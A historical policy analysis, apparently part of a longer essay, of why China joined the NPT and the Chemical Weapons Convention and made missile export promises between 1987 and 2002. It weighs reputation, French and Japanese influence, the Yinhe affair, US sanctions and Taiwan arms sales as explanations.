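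China was mending its relations with other countries. It abstained instead of blocking the Security Council from authorising force against Iraq. It was making peace with Vietnam after more than a decade of hostility, and it had just let Mongolia ship goods through Chinese ports. According to the Los Angeles Times, Li Peng told Kaifu that China was making "very conscious efforts" to improve relations with its neighbours. Gill and Medeiros say it is "no coincidence" that China signed up to the NPT during this campaign, and add that a government trying to remake its image becomes easier for outsiders to influence.

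China's nuclear exports were also attracting attention, since the reactor it was building in Algeria had become public that spring. *China and Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (Nanthasakunkan, 2010), a master's thesis for Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, lists the Algerian deal among the things that had damaged China's image, along with its nuclear cooperation with Iran and Pakistan. The thesis concludes that China joined the treaty to repair its image as a major power. That is plausible, but a good image in 1991 would also have helped China recover foreign loans, and the conclusion does not separate the two motives.

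Kan describes the NPT accession, the CWC signature and the missile promises of 1991–1992 together as steps to "mollify concerns" about China's role in proliferation. The phrase fits a government managing its reputation, and the steps must have looked like a single policy from Washington. But the demand for the missile promises came almost entirely from the United States. Well over a hundred governments had already joined the NPT, and China would have had to explain to them why it was staying out even if Washington had said nothing.

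### Did France decide it?

In June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced, without warning Beijing, that France would join the NPT, and called on the other countries outside the treaty to do the same. France had stayed out for two decades to protect the independence of its nuclear force, though it had voluntarily kept to the treaty's terms since at least 1976. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* pointed out that China was now the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not agreed to the treaty.

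The case for crediting France is that its refusal to join let China say that a Western democracy shared its doubts. Once France agreed to join, the main holdouts besides China were countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which, unlike China, would have had to give up the bomb under the treaty. About two months after Mitterrand's announcement, Li Peng announced that China would join too.

Medeiros accepts that France hurried China along but denies that it changed the outcome. Before Mitterrand spoke, Chinese officials had been debating the treaty since 1987 or 1988, Zou had published her article, and China had sent observers to the review conference. Later in June, Reginald Bartholomew, the US under secretary of state for international security affairs, visited Beijing to urge China to sign. Chinese officials told him they were "seriously considering" it, which Medeiros reads as diplomatic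 code for an imminent decision. A government that still opposed the treaty at the end of May is unlikely to have been so close to signing two or three weeks later.

China ended up joining before France. It acceded in March 1992, and France did so on 3 August, according to the US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). This doesn't settle the argument, because a government anxious not to come last would also have good reason to hurry, but it does show that China was not waiting for France to accede.

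Medeiros is right about the direction of Chinese policy, but he overstates the case when he calls the decision "already inevitable". Sending observers does not commit a country to joining. France had sent observers in 1989 and took two more years to decide. If France had also stayed out, Chinese leaders could have let the debate continue for years without any effect on exports.

China's later decision to sign the nuclear test ban treaty followed a similar pattern. France finished its final series of tests in early 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. China announced a moratorium in July and signed the treaty in September, although Gill and Medeiros found deep reservations among the military and its scientists. This was the second time in five years that China had given way soon after France left it alone among the nuclear powers. The test ban was a sacrifice because it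 would limit the modernisation of China's arsenal, though China lessened the effect by testing in June and again on 29 July, the day before its moratorium began. The comparison suggests that isolation could move China even when joining a treaty meant giving up something it valued.

### Was Japan's aid a form of pressure?

Li Peng made his announcement on the first day of Kaifu's visit. The Japanese prime minister was the first head of government from a large industrial democracy to come to Beijing since the killings. The visit restored normal relations between the two countries, and Kaifu had put nuclear proliferation and arms sales high on his agenda. His spokesman, Sadaaki Numata, told reporters that Japan, as a country that had been attacked with nuclear weapons, felt strongly about the treaty.

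According to Medeiros, Japan supplied about 70 per cent of the development aid China received and had suspended much of it in 1989. During the visit Kaifu announced $1.5 million for victims of the summer's floods, and the two sides discussed $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects. Li Peng said publicly that relations had "returned to normal".

These sums were large, but there is little evidence that China signed the NPT in exchange for them. Japan had suspended its aid over the killings in Beijing, not over the NPT, and Medeiros doesn't report that Kaifu made the loans conditional on the treaty. China's Foreign Ministry said it would attach no conditions of its own to signing. By the time Kaifu arrived, Chinese officials had already told Bartholomew that they were close to a decision.

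Four years later Japan did use its aid as pressure over nuclear weapons. It suspended its grants to China over the Chinese test of May 1995, then froze them for the rest of the year after its parliament passed a resolution against the testing. When China tested again in July 1996, Japan considered also withholding its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but did not. After China signed the test ban, the two governments negotiated new loans worth about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants. Gill and Medeiros, who give this history, add that some analysts thought China had cancelled a test in the autumn of 1995 to avoid losing more aid.

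In that dispute Japan named the conduct it objected to, imposed a penalty, and lifted it after the conduct stopped. Nothing so specific seems to have happened in 1991. China had nearly reached a decision and chose to present it to the visitor who would value it most, at a time when it wanted both Japan's money and the visit itself. Japan therefore offered something closer to a reward than to pressure, which mainly helps explain when and where China announced the decision. But the NPT decision cannot be treated as purely a bid for respect, because the leaders who approved it could expect both a better reputation and more money, and did not have to decide which they wanted more.

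### Chemical weapons: a different objection

China had objected to the NPT in principle for decades before it found that membership would place almost no burden on it. It agreed with the principle of the Chemical Weapons Convention but disliked the burdens that came with joining.

Few countries have suffered as much from chemical weapons as China. According to estimates in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview*, Japan carried out roughly 2,000 chemical attacks on Chinese territory between 1937 and 1945, causing more than 80,000 casualties. The retreating Japanese army left behind some 700,000 chemical munitions, many still leaking and injuring people decades later. In 1952 the new Communist government joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war.

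China had taken part since the early 1980s in the Geneva talks that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it could not complain that others had written the rules without it, as it did about the NPT. In December 1988 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen called for a complete ban "as soon as possible". China also repeated its familiar demand that the two superpowers destroy their chemical stockpiles first because they had the largest. This time the treaty gave China what it was asking for, since the ban covered the superpowers too.

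It also had something to gain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012) records that in February 1992 China proposed that any country which had left chemical weapons on another's territory should have to remove them at its own expense. Japan's ambassador objected that the proposal singled out his country, though he accepted that Japan would take responsibility. The finished convention requires members to destroy whatever chemical weapons they have abandoned abroad. China could now point to a treaty when it asked Japan to clean up, and in August 1996 Japan announced a ten-year plan to do so. (The work went far more slowly than that.)

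China disliked the inspections. In August 1992 its negotiator, Hou Zhitong, complained that the draft would subject "an extremely large number" of ordinary chemical plants to declarations and inspection for no good reason. He called it "totally unreasonable" to include plants that worked on space chemistry, and predicted trouble for the chemical industries of developing countries. When Qian signed the convention on 13 January 1993, he said it was "not perfect" and that its drawbacks mainly concerned verification. He hoped members would correct them in practice.

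Those complaints had substance. By 2008 China had declared 1,855 industrial sites under the convention, of which 1,737 were open to inspection, about a third of the total for all members. By 2013 it had received more than 300 inspections. In 1989 the head of a Chinese delegation had told a conference in Canberra that "China neither possesses nor produces chemical weapons". On ratifying the convention in 1997, China had to make an embarrassing admission that it had once run a small offensive programme, which it said it had since dismantled. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but a government that cared only about its image might have preferred not to make the second.

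Reputation alone is therefore a poor explanation for why China joined the CWC. China also had an old grievance and a practical interest in the Japanese clean-up, and the treaty treated it as an equal. Reputation may help to explain why China ratified just before the convention came into force, since after the starting date was set, China would have had to explain to other developing countries why it was not a member from the first day.

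China issued its first public export rules on dangerous chemicals, the Regulations on Controlled Chemicals, on 27 December 1995. They followed a year of American accusations. In March the United States alleged that China was discussing chemical weapons sales with Iran, and in November a Pentagon official, Bruce Riedel, told a congressional committee that Chinese firms had supplied Iran with ingredients for chemical weapons and help in building plants. The contents of the regulations suggest that China was preparing to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the timing alone would suggest a response to Washington. The rules covered exports of everything on the convention's lists and nothing else. China had already signed the convention, which would require such rules, and issued them sixteen months before ratifying it.

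### The Yinhe

After the signature but before the regulations, a dispute over a ship did lasting harm to China's trust in American accusations. In late July 1993, half a year after Qian signed the convention, the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have industrial uses but can also go into chemical weapons. Washington wanted the ship to turn back. China investigated, announced that the chemicals were not on board, and refused to turn the ship back.

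The Americans did not believe it. Their warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, and they persuaded governments in the region to keep it out of port. The ship spent more than three weeks in international waters, running short of fuel and fresh water, before China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The search began on 28 August, with Saudi and American participation, and found neither chemical. On 4 September representatives of all three governments signed a document certifying this result.

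In a statement that day, China's Foreign Ministry relied heavily on the new treaty. It said that China, as a signatory, took its obligations very seriously even though the convention had "yet to take effect", and that it had already forbidden exports of the two chemicals to certain regions. The shipping company demanded $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation. A State Department spokesman rejected the claim, saying that Washington had told China before the search that it would accept no financial liability. American officials called the affair "unfortunate" but did not apologise.

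Hua Di, a Chinese researcher then at Stanford University, said that the chemicals had been on the ship's original manifest but that Chinese customs had held them back. If he was right, American intelligence had a genuine document but didn't know that China's controls had worked and stopped the shipment. Some American officials suspected instead that China had planted the story to embarrass them, but they had no evidence.

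Chinese officials and the Chinese public came to cite the *Yinhe* as a standard example of American bullying. State media later called it an "unforgettable humiliation". They also claimed that the United States had cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and gave this as a reason for building China's own system, BeiDou. President Jiang Zemin chose conciliation, using a slogan about building confidence and avoiding confrontation, and some military officers thought this was weak of him.

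This result is awkward for the view that reputation drove Chinese policy. China had signed the convention partly to look like a responsible state. Within months the United States refused to take its word, was proved wrong and paid no compensation. A government that cared only about its reputation might have concluded that good behaviour earned it no credit. Yet China issued the chemical regulations two years later and ratified the convention on time. Either it cared more about other audiences than about Washington, or it had its own reasons for wanting the treaty. The history of Japanese gas attacks makes the second explanation easy to believe.

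The damage showed in how China answered later accusations. In February 1996, the United States accused a Chinese company of selling ring magnets to Pakistan's enrichment plant. This time the accusation was true, but a Chinese spokesman replied that earlier American charges about nuclear technology and weapons had been "proved false". In April, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the case for sanctions as based on "rumours", according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011). Neither statement had to name the *Yinhe* for the reference to be clear.

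### After joining

The magnet sale, worth about $70,000, came after China had joined the NPT, and chemical exports followed a similar pattern. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals over suspected chemical transfers to Iran in 1997, the year China ratified the CWC, and again in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2005. American suspicions could be wrong, as they were about the *Yinhe*, but China's own commerce ministry later published cases in which private Chinese companies had tried to export controlled chemicals and equipment to Iran and North Korea.

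Concern for reputation does little to prevent sales that almost nobody knows about. China's own leaders may not have known about the magnet sale either, since officials at the state nuclear corporation said it had gone ahead without government approval.

Depending on the audience, concern for its reputation could even give China a reason to keep selling nuclear technology. Many developing countries had accepted the NPT because it promised them civilian nuclear technology, and they would not have admired China for refusing to sell it. When the United States asked China in 1995 to stop its nuclear trade with Iran, Qian Qichen answered, correctly, that no international law or agreement prohibited it. China could interpret its duties narrowly and continue its nuclear exports while still satisfying most of the governments whose approval it had sought by joining.

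After the magnet sale became public, Medeiros writes, Chinese officials recognised that their unpublished export rules were too weak and that this weakness was hurting China's image and foreign policy. So concern for reputation did eventually affect what Chinese companies shipped, but it took a leaked American intelligence finding and the threat of sanctions.

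## Sanctions: the dispute over Chinese missile exports

Concern for reputation explains little about China's missile exports, since the only international regime that tried to limit them was a group of supplier states, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Yet between 1988 and 2000 China made a series of promises to limit its missile sales. It made most of these promises to the United States, often while American sanctions were in force or likely to follow.

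A sanction is a penalty, usually a loss of trade, that a government imposes on another country or its companies for their conduct. The threat of one may be enough to stop a sale. Imposing one does damage and makes later threats more credible. It also gives the government something to offer, because a country that ignored the threat may still make concessions to have the sanction lifted.

Lists of sanctions make threats look less effective than they were, because they record only the penalties that governments imposed. They largely consist of cases where a threat failed, and they omit any sale that China dropped for fear of a penalty. They also miss cases like that of the ring magnets in 1996, when the United States threatened China, obtained a nuclear nonproliferation promise and imposed no lasting penalty.

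The absence of sanctions doesn't prove that a threat worked, however. China may never have intended to make the sale, or American officials may have avoided finding out about it. A 1990 American law required penalties once the president determined that a foreign company had knowingly traded in certain missile goods, unless he waived the penalties. An administration that didn't want to penalise China could put off the determination. Kan reports that some observers thought the Clinton administration did this over the M-11, the missile at the centre of the dispute.

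### Did the M-11 cross the line?

The founders of the MTCR wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994), they based the 300-kilometre range threshold on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. They based the 500-kilogram payload threshold on an intelligence estimate that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much.

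China developed the M-11 for export and advertised a payload of 800 kilograms and a range of 290 kilometres (Wolfsthal gives 280). It argued that the guidelines did not cover missiles with a range below 300 kilometres. American officials replied that a missile flies further with a lighter warhead, and that the M-11 would exceed 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. They called this its "inherent capability". They had the better argument, because the buyer chooses the payload. Under China's reading, a manufacturer could escape the guidelines by advertising a heavier payload.

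The parties also disagreed about what China had shipped. The MTCR puts complete missiles above a range and payload threshold in Category I, and most components and materials in Category II. American law set heavier penalties for Category I, so the penalties depended on whether the crates that reached Pakistan held missiles or parts.

### The first promises, 1987–1992

The first American sanction on China over missiles concerned the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran was using against tankers in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987, after a Silkworm hit a tanker flying the American flag, the Reagan administration stopped relaxing its controls on high-technology exports to China. China denied selling the missiles, even when an American official showed its foreign minister satellite photographs of them being loaded. It gave a private assurance in November, but another shipment reached Iran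 in December, and American officials heard that it was part of an old contract. In March 1988 the foreign minister said publicly that China had taken strict measures to keep Silkworms from reaching Iran, and the United States lifted the sanction.

That same month American officials discovered that China had sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, with a range of some 2,650 kilometres. Washington imposed no sanctions and didn't ask China to cancel the deal, but it wanted a promise of no more such sales. In September Deng Xiaoping privately assured Frank Carlucci, the US defense secretary, that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Carlucci told Deng that the United States would let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets, for which China charged $15 million to $30 million a launch. Medeiros also thinks China wanted to protect its growing military cooperation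 with the United States. This was probably one of the more successful uses of American influence over Chinese missile exports, though it wouldn't appear on a list of sanctions.

Carlucci had not asked what "intermediate-range" meant. China was already offering Syria the M-9, with a range of 600 kilometres, and discussing the M-11 with Pakistan, which isn't in the Middle East. After the Tiananmen killings, the United States stopped military sales and satellite licences, and so lost most of its leverage over China. In mid-1990, American intelligence detected one M-11 training missile and its launcher in Pakistan.

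President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions on 27 May 1991 but did not impose them until 25 June. A few days before they were imposed, Reginald Bartholomew offered in Beijing to drop them if China would follow the MTCR guidelines. Chinese officials refused, although on the same visit they were encouraging about the NPT.

The sanctions barred two companies, China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, from buying controlled American missile technology for two years. Washington also blocked sales of fast computers, affecting 20 pending licences worth $30 million, and stopped new satellite licences. The satellite ban was well targeted because Great Wall sold satellite launches as well as missile technology. Bush was also addressing a domestic audience. Two days after announcing the sanctions, he renewed China's most-favoured-nation (MFN)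 status, the ordinary tariff treatment that many members of Congress wanted to make conditional.

The United States won a commitment from China by offering to lift the sanctions, after the threat of sanctions had failed. In November 1991 James Baker became the first American secretary of state to visit China officially since the Tiananmen killings. After talks that nearly collapsed, he announced that China intended to follow the MTCR's guidelines and parameters, and that this covered the M-9 and M-11 missiles. China itself said only that it "may consider observing" them. Washington demanded the promise in writing, and Bush asked Premier Li Peng for it himself when they met in New York in January. The letter arrived in February, and the United States waived the sanctions on 23 March 1992. China also cancelled its M-9 contract with Syria, which had already made a down payment.

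This sequence is good evidence of American influence. Washington set a specific condition for lifting a specific penalty, and China met it in stages while it waited for the waiver. But Baker's visit was itself a reward, because Deng was trying to restart his economic reforms against conservative opposition and needed to show that dealing with the West produced results. The sanctions might have achieved much less a year earlier, or against a leadership that did not want to see Baker.

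### The F-16s and the sanctions of 1993

In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. In 1982 the United States had promised Beijing that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quantity or quality, and would gradually fall. The administration pointed to China's purchase of 24 advanced Russian fighters. Bush was also far behind in an election campaign, and he announced the sale at the Texas factory that built the planes. He privately told Chinese leaders about his political reasons and promised to make it up to them if he won. (He lost.)

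In November, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan. Medeiros thinks this was probably retaliation for the F-16 sale, and Wolfsthal suggests that China may have hoped to get the sale cancelled. The timing supports both explanations, since China seems not to have acted on its M-11 contract with Pakistan for most of 1992, then delivered the missiles two months after Bush's announcement. But the contract was older than the F-16 sale, and China had never said in its own words that its promise covered the M-11. Baker later acknowledged that the promise probably did not. The F-16 sale may have given China a reason to deliver missiles that it already believed it could sell.

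On 24 August 1993, while American warships were still following the *Yinhe*, the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on ten Chinese entities and Pakistan's defence ministry after determining that China had sent components of M-11 missiles. The CIA believed that China had sent whole missiles, but the State Department considered the evidence insufficient. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the sanctions denied their targets new licences for items in the MTCR annex, and American government contracts involving those items, for two years.

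This time Washington offered within a month to waive the sanctions in return for a firmer promise, and it made the offer again in November. China did not accept, and a senior diplomat said it might have to reconsider its commitment to the MTCR. In December Clinton approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted some commercial satellites from the sanctions. China agreed to talk in January 1994, but another round in March made little progress. Wolfsthal says the satellite concession "had no noticeable impact on Chinese attitudes or behavior", which is true of exports but not quite of China's willingness to meet.

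Medeiros thinks a larger threat had kept China from settling the missile dispute. Clinton had made the renewal of China's MFN status depend on human rights, and Chinese leaders were determined to defeat the policy. In mid-1994 Clinton dropped the condition and renewed the status anyway. That autumn China proposed a settlement on missiles, apparently the first time it had taken the initiative on the subject. The missile sanctions had already been in force for a year, so they alone don't explain the change. China appears to have been more willing to bargain over a limited penalty once it no longer faced a much larger one.

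### What the 1994 agreement left out

In a joint statement on 4 October 1994, the United States agreed to lift the sanctions, and China agreed that it would then export no ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These terms settled the argument over range and payload in Washington's favour and were stricter than the MTCR, which does not ban such sales outright. Washington waived the sanctions on 1 November.

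China had still not said in public that the M-11 met the definition, and the ban covered only complete missiles. *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994), a report for the US government's information service, quotes Secretary of State Warren Christopher calling the commitment "not ambiguous" and saying that it extended to missile components. His department was more cautious in a fact sheet issued the same day, calling the agreement a first step and saying the United States would keep working for a Chinese commitment to control "missile-related exports" under the current guidelines.

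In 1995, about a year after Christopher made his claim, Chinese vice foreign minister Liu Huaqiu contradicted it. He told American officials that China followed the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" but had never accepted its annex, which lists missile components, materials and production equipment. China could therefore claim to be keeping its promise while its companies sold nearly everything needed to build a missile.

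American intelligence reportedly concluded that China had supplied Pakistan with blueprints and equipment for a factory to make missiles or their main components. Construction apparently began in 1995. Chinese companies also sold Iran guidance parts and machine tools, some of which went towards a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, which the MTCR did not restrict. The 1994 agreement may have ended sales of complete missiles above the MTCR threshold, but a factory can supply a buyer for decades and is harder than a missile to spot in a satellite photograph.

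### Why China read its promises narrowly

Few Chinese officials thought their country's missile exports broke a rule that deserved respect. Medeiros searched China's main foreign policy journals of the 1980s and found almost no discussion of missile proliferation. Chinese officials formed their low opinion of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) largely while answering American complaints.

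Chinese officials objected that a missile is only one way to deliver a bomb, and that a modern strike aircraft can be more accurate and carry more. The United States sold such aircraft all over the world, and it supplied Britain with Trident missiles far more powerful than any that China was exporting. "I think a missile is a rather innocent sort of weapon," Sha Zukang told a conference in 1999. Wolfsthal, who supported sanctions, admits that the American position on missiles and aircraft was "a clear double standard". He adds that China had reason to worry more about aircraft, since its air force was weak and it had been within range of other countries' missiles for years.

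Chinese defence firms wanted the money from missile exports because the government had cut its weapons orders in the 1980s and told them to find other income. One of the main missile institutes had found no foreign customers for its satellite launches by 1984, so it began designing the M-9 purely for export. It took the "M" from the English word "missile" and showed buyers a model before running any tests. Another unit started work on the M-11 a year later.

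Weak government control made the problem worse but doesn't fully explain it. The company that sold the DF-3s to Saudi Arabia, Poly Technologies, belonged to the army's general staff, and Deng's son-in-law was its general manager for many years. The deal reportedly brought in nearly $3 billion for missiles the army was about to retire. But the top leadership followed the negotiations throughout, and the Foreign Ministry supported the sale because it wanted Saudi Arabia to switch its recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, which Saudi Arabia did in 1990.

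By the mid-1990s complete missiles had become less attractive to sell. The Iran-Iraq war had ended, cheap Russian weapons had flooded the market, and the Chinese government had capped profits on arms exports at 5 per cent. Launching satellites paid better and caused less trouble. But China still had strategic interests, especially in Pakistan. Chinese generals had close ties to Pakistan's military and did not want to cancel contracts they had already signed.

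American officials were slow to adjust. In April 1998 they offered more satellite launches, a standing waiver of the Tiananmen restrictions on satellites and support for China's entry into the MTCR. In return they wanted full missile export controls and an end to aid for Iran's ground-to-ground missiles. China refused. The offer might have appealed to a company looking for customers, but by then the Chinese government wanted other things from Washington.

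### Taiwan becomes part of the price

After the F-16 sale, Chinese negotiators increasingly answered US complaints about missile exports to Pakistan by objecting to US arms sales to Taiwan. They argued that if the United States could arm Taiwan to preserve a balance with the mainland, China could arm Pakistan to preserve one with India. They also argued that if Washington could interpret its 1982 promise loosely, China could do the same with the MTCR.

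The American delegations were poorly equipped to reply because they consisted mainly of arms control specialists who had no authority to discuss Taiwan. Liu Huaqiu, who led the talks for China, was an expert on the United States and knew less about the MTCR. Relations worsened further in 1995, when the United States gave Taiwan's president a visa to visit his old university and China responded with military exercises and missile tests near the island.

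When relations recovered, Taiwan became part of the bargaining. Before the presidential summit of October 1997, Clinton privately assured President Jiang Zemin that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. At the summit, China agreed to stop selling cruise missiles to Iran. Clinton repeated the assurance publicly when he visited China in June 1998, and added that Washington did not support "two Chinas" or Taiwan's membership of organisations made up of states. Jiang had meanwhile agreed to prevent exports that could "in any way assist" ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons in India or Pakistan. According to Medeiros, Jiang agreed to this against the advice of the Foreign Ministry's arms control experts.

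The nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had carried out that spring were another reason for this promise, besides the Taiwan statement. The text in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China-US Summit* (1998) begins with these tests. Three weeks before the summit, China had voted for a UN Security Council resolution asking all states to prevent exports to the two countries' nuclear and missile programmes, so its promise to Clinton partly repeated what it had already supported.

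China did not keep the promise for long. Gary Samore, who handled nonproliferation on Clinton's National Security Council, told Medeiros that Chinese firms began giving more help to Pakistan's missile programmes in late 1998. By 2000 this included work on the Shaheen-2, a medium-range missile well over the MTCR threshold. Chinese officials claimed China had helped only with missiles that could not carry nuclear weapons, such as the M-11.

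The drawback of tying promises to good relations became clear in May 1999, when China suspended its arms control and nonproliferation talks with the United States after NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombing had nothing to do with missiles in Pakistan, but Beijing now treated both as part of the same relationship. Not every such bargain failed, however. In July 2000, US Defense Secretary William Cohen said China had kept its promise not to ship cruise missiles to Iran.

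### American missile defence

China had two objections to American missile defense plans. A national system threatened its small nuclear deterrent, which around 2000 included only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. If the Americans fired four interceptors at each incoming missile, a "thin" system of 100 interceptors could engage 25 missiles, more than China could launch at the continental United States. China also objected to smaller systems on Taiwan because it relied on the threat of missile strikes to intimidate the island and expected the systems to bring American and Taiwanese forces closer together.

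Chinese officials openly linked these plans to their export promises. In 1999 Sha warned that China might review its policies on arms control and nonproliferation. According to Kan, China reportedly told Cohen in July 2000 that it would continue missile proliferation if the United States provided Taiwan with missile defences. Medeiros considers missile defence a necessary condition for several Chinese reversals, including renewed aid to Pakistan and new missile-related aid to Libya and North Korea.

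The evidence that American missile defence plans led China to expand its missile help to Pakistan is weaker. Chinese firms began to expand that help in late 1998, but the Clinton administration did not accelerate its plans for national missile defence until early 1999. Defences for Taiwan are a more plausible cause, because China and the United States had already discussed them around the June 1998 summit. American officials had offered to withhold the more advanced systems from Taiwan if China ended its missile cooperation with Iran, but China wanted all of them withheld. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 also gave China a strong reason to help Pakistan whatever Washington did. Medeiros acknowledges that motive, and he can't tell whether Chinese leaders ordered the exports as a signal or stopped trying to prevent them.

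His better evidence comes from Geneva, where governments were preparing to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The treaty would have suited China, which had a large stock and had stopped production, and it would have restricted India. In January 1999 Chinese diplomats came to Washington with detailed proposals, better prepared than the Americans. After the United States accelerated missile defence, China insisted on parallel negotiations about weapons in space, and the talks stalled. China had been ready to pursue the treaty, and gave it up soon after an American decision it had warned against. But it did not withdraw from the NPT or the CWC, and Medeiros found no sign that it was considering this.

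China's counter-pressure achieved little. In 2000, American officials cited China's reaction when Clinton postponed a decision on deploying missile defences. But the next administration withdrew from the 1972 treaty that limited such defences and went ahead with deployment.

### The November 2000 pledge

In September 1999 the CIA said publicly that Pakistan had Chinese M-11 missiles. This revived the possibility of Category I sanctions, and Senator Jesse Helms held up the confirmation of senior officials to force the administration to act on the intelligence. Talks with China resumed in mid-2000. American negotiators warned that if China left the matter unsettled, it would get off to a bad start with the next president, and that a Republican president would certainly impose wide sanctions.

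On 21 November China announced that it did not intend to help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), defines such missiles by the MTCR's range and payload thresholds but does not mention the MTCR. China also promised to publish export rules for missile technology, including dual-use goods.

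In exchange, the United States waived its sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran, and penalised the recipients instead. It also resumed processing licences for American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The same day, eight years after the reported M-11 delivery, the State Department determined that Chinese entities had transferred Category I items to Pakistan. Because the waiver accompanied the determination, China never faced a Category I sanction for that delivery.

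The threat of sanctions seems to have worked here without sanctions being imposed, but other factors also contributed. Kenneth Lieberthal, the senior Asia expert on Clinton's National Security Council, told Medeiros that by September the Chinese leadership had already decided to seek good relations with whoever won the election. A Chinese official involved in the talks said he had felt more pressure for a deal from his own side than from the Americans.

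The agreement broke down within months. In 2001 the *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. China denied it and also argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. American officials had heard much the same argument about the Silkworms in 1987, and apparently they had again failed to settle the point in writing.

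On 1 September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. In China's case, American law defines a sanctioned "person" to include any government activity connected with missiles, electronics, space systems or military aircraft, so the penalty stopped satellite licences for all of China for two years. The Arms Control Association reports that, in the month before 1 September, a State Department spokesman had said that sanctions were "certainly not our preferred course". According to the Association's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks*, Washington wanted China to deal with the older contracts and create formal export controls before it would waive the sanctions.

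China published the missile rules on 25 August 2002, almost two years after promising them. *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon 2002) connects them directly to the November 2000 agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *China Sets Regulations for Technology Exports* attributes part of the delay to the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, and notes that Washington had announced sanctions on nine Chinese firms only a month before the rules were published. Liu Jieyi, the Chinese official who presented the rules, said in *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles* that China's move towards a market economy required export controls based on law. That was a real problem, since a government can't supervise private exporters through unpublished orders to state companies, but it doesn't explain why China had promised these particular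 rules to the United States in 2000.

Sanctions were at least as frequent afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the George W. Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese entities ten times by April 2004, for transfers involving missiles and chemical weapons. A law passed in 2000 had made sanctions easier to impose by letting the United States penalise suppliers to Iran on "credible information", so Chinese exports had not necessarily become worse. Many of the sanctions also cost the companies little. Kan says that the chemical sanctions of 2001 and 2002 had no economic effect, because the targets had no American government contracts, aid or licensed trade to lose.

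### Would China have limited its exports anyway?

Medeiros's case for major American influence depends on how little support missile controls had inside China. The army and the aerospace industry opposed them. In 1997 a scientist at the country's main rocket academy argued that China should export as much missile technology as it could before the MTCR became a treaty. Some Foreign Ministry officials thought China would eventually have to join but wanted to extract as many concessions as possible first.

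Other countries' example did not have much effect either. The MTCR grew from 8 members in 1989 to 34 in 2001, among them Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Developing countries had helped to draw China into the NPT, but China did not follow them into the MTCR, even though the United States offered its support.

Without American pressure, China would probably have made few formal promises about missiles, and perhaps none in the 1990s. It is harder to say how many more missiles it would have sold. Demand fell for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and satellite launches gave the industry a better business, although the Americans had opened that market partly to replace missile income. The cancelled sale to Syria is the best evidence that pressure stopped an actual export, because the buyer had already paid a deposit.

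## Threats and rewards together: how China's nuclear export controls were made

The United States mostly threatened penalties over China's missile exports and then offered to lift them. On nuclear exports, it could also offer to put into effect a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement that would let American companies sell China reactors. Congress had blocked the agreement until the president could certify that China had changed its conduct.

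In a conditional bargain, one government threatens a penalty if the other's conduct continues, offers a reward if it stops, and specifies what evidence will show whether it has stopped. Without an agreed rule about evidence, the seller may collect the reward and keep selling, or stop selling and never receive the reward. The United States did not have all three parts in place until 1996. In its earlier disputes with China, over nuclear sales to Algeria and Iran, it relied mainly on pressure.

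### The Algerian reactor

In early 1991, American satellites detected an Algerian reactor that China and Algeria described as a research reactor of up to 15 megawatts. But it was a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making bomb material, and its cooling towers looked large enough for 50 megawatts. Burr (2007) published declassified American papers on the dispute in *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*. One includes an estimate that a 50-megawatt reactor could produce enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year, depending on the fuel.

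The Algerian site had no power lines, and an anti-aircraft battery stood nearby. On 11 April the *Washington Times*, relying on military intelligence sources, reported that China was helping Algeria develop nuclear weapons. State Department analysts were worried but unconvinced, noting that Algeria had kept the battery there only during the Gulf War.

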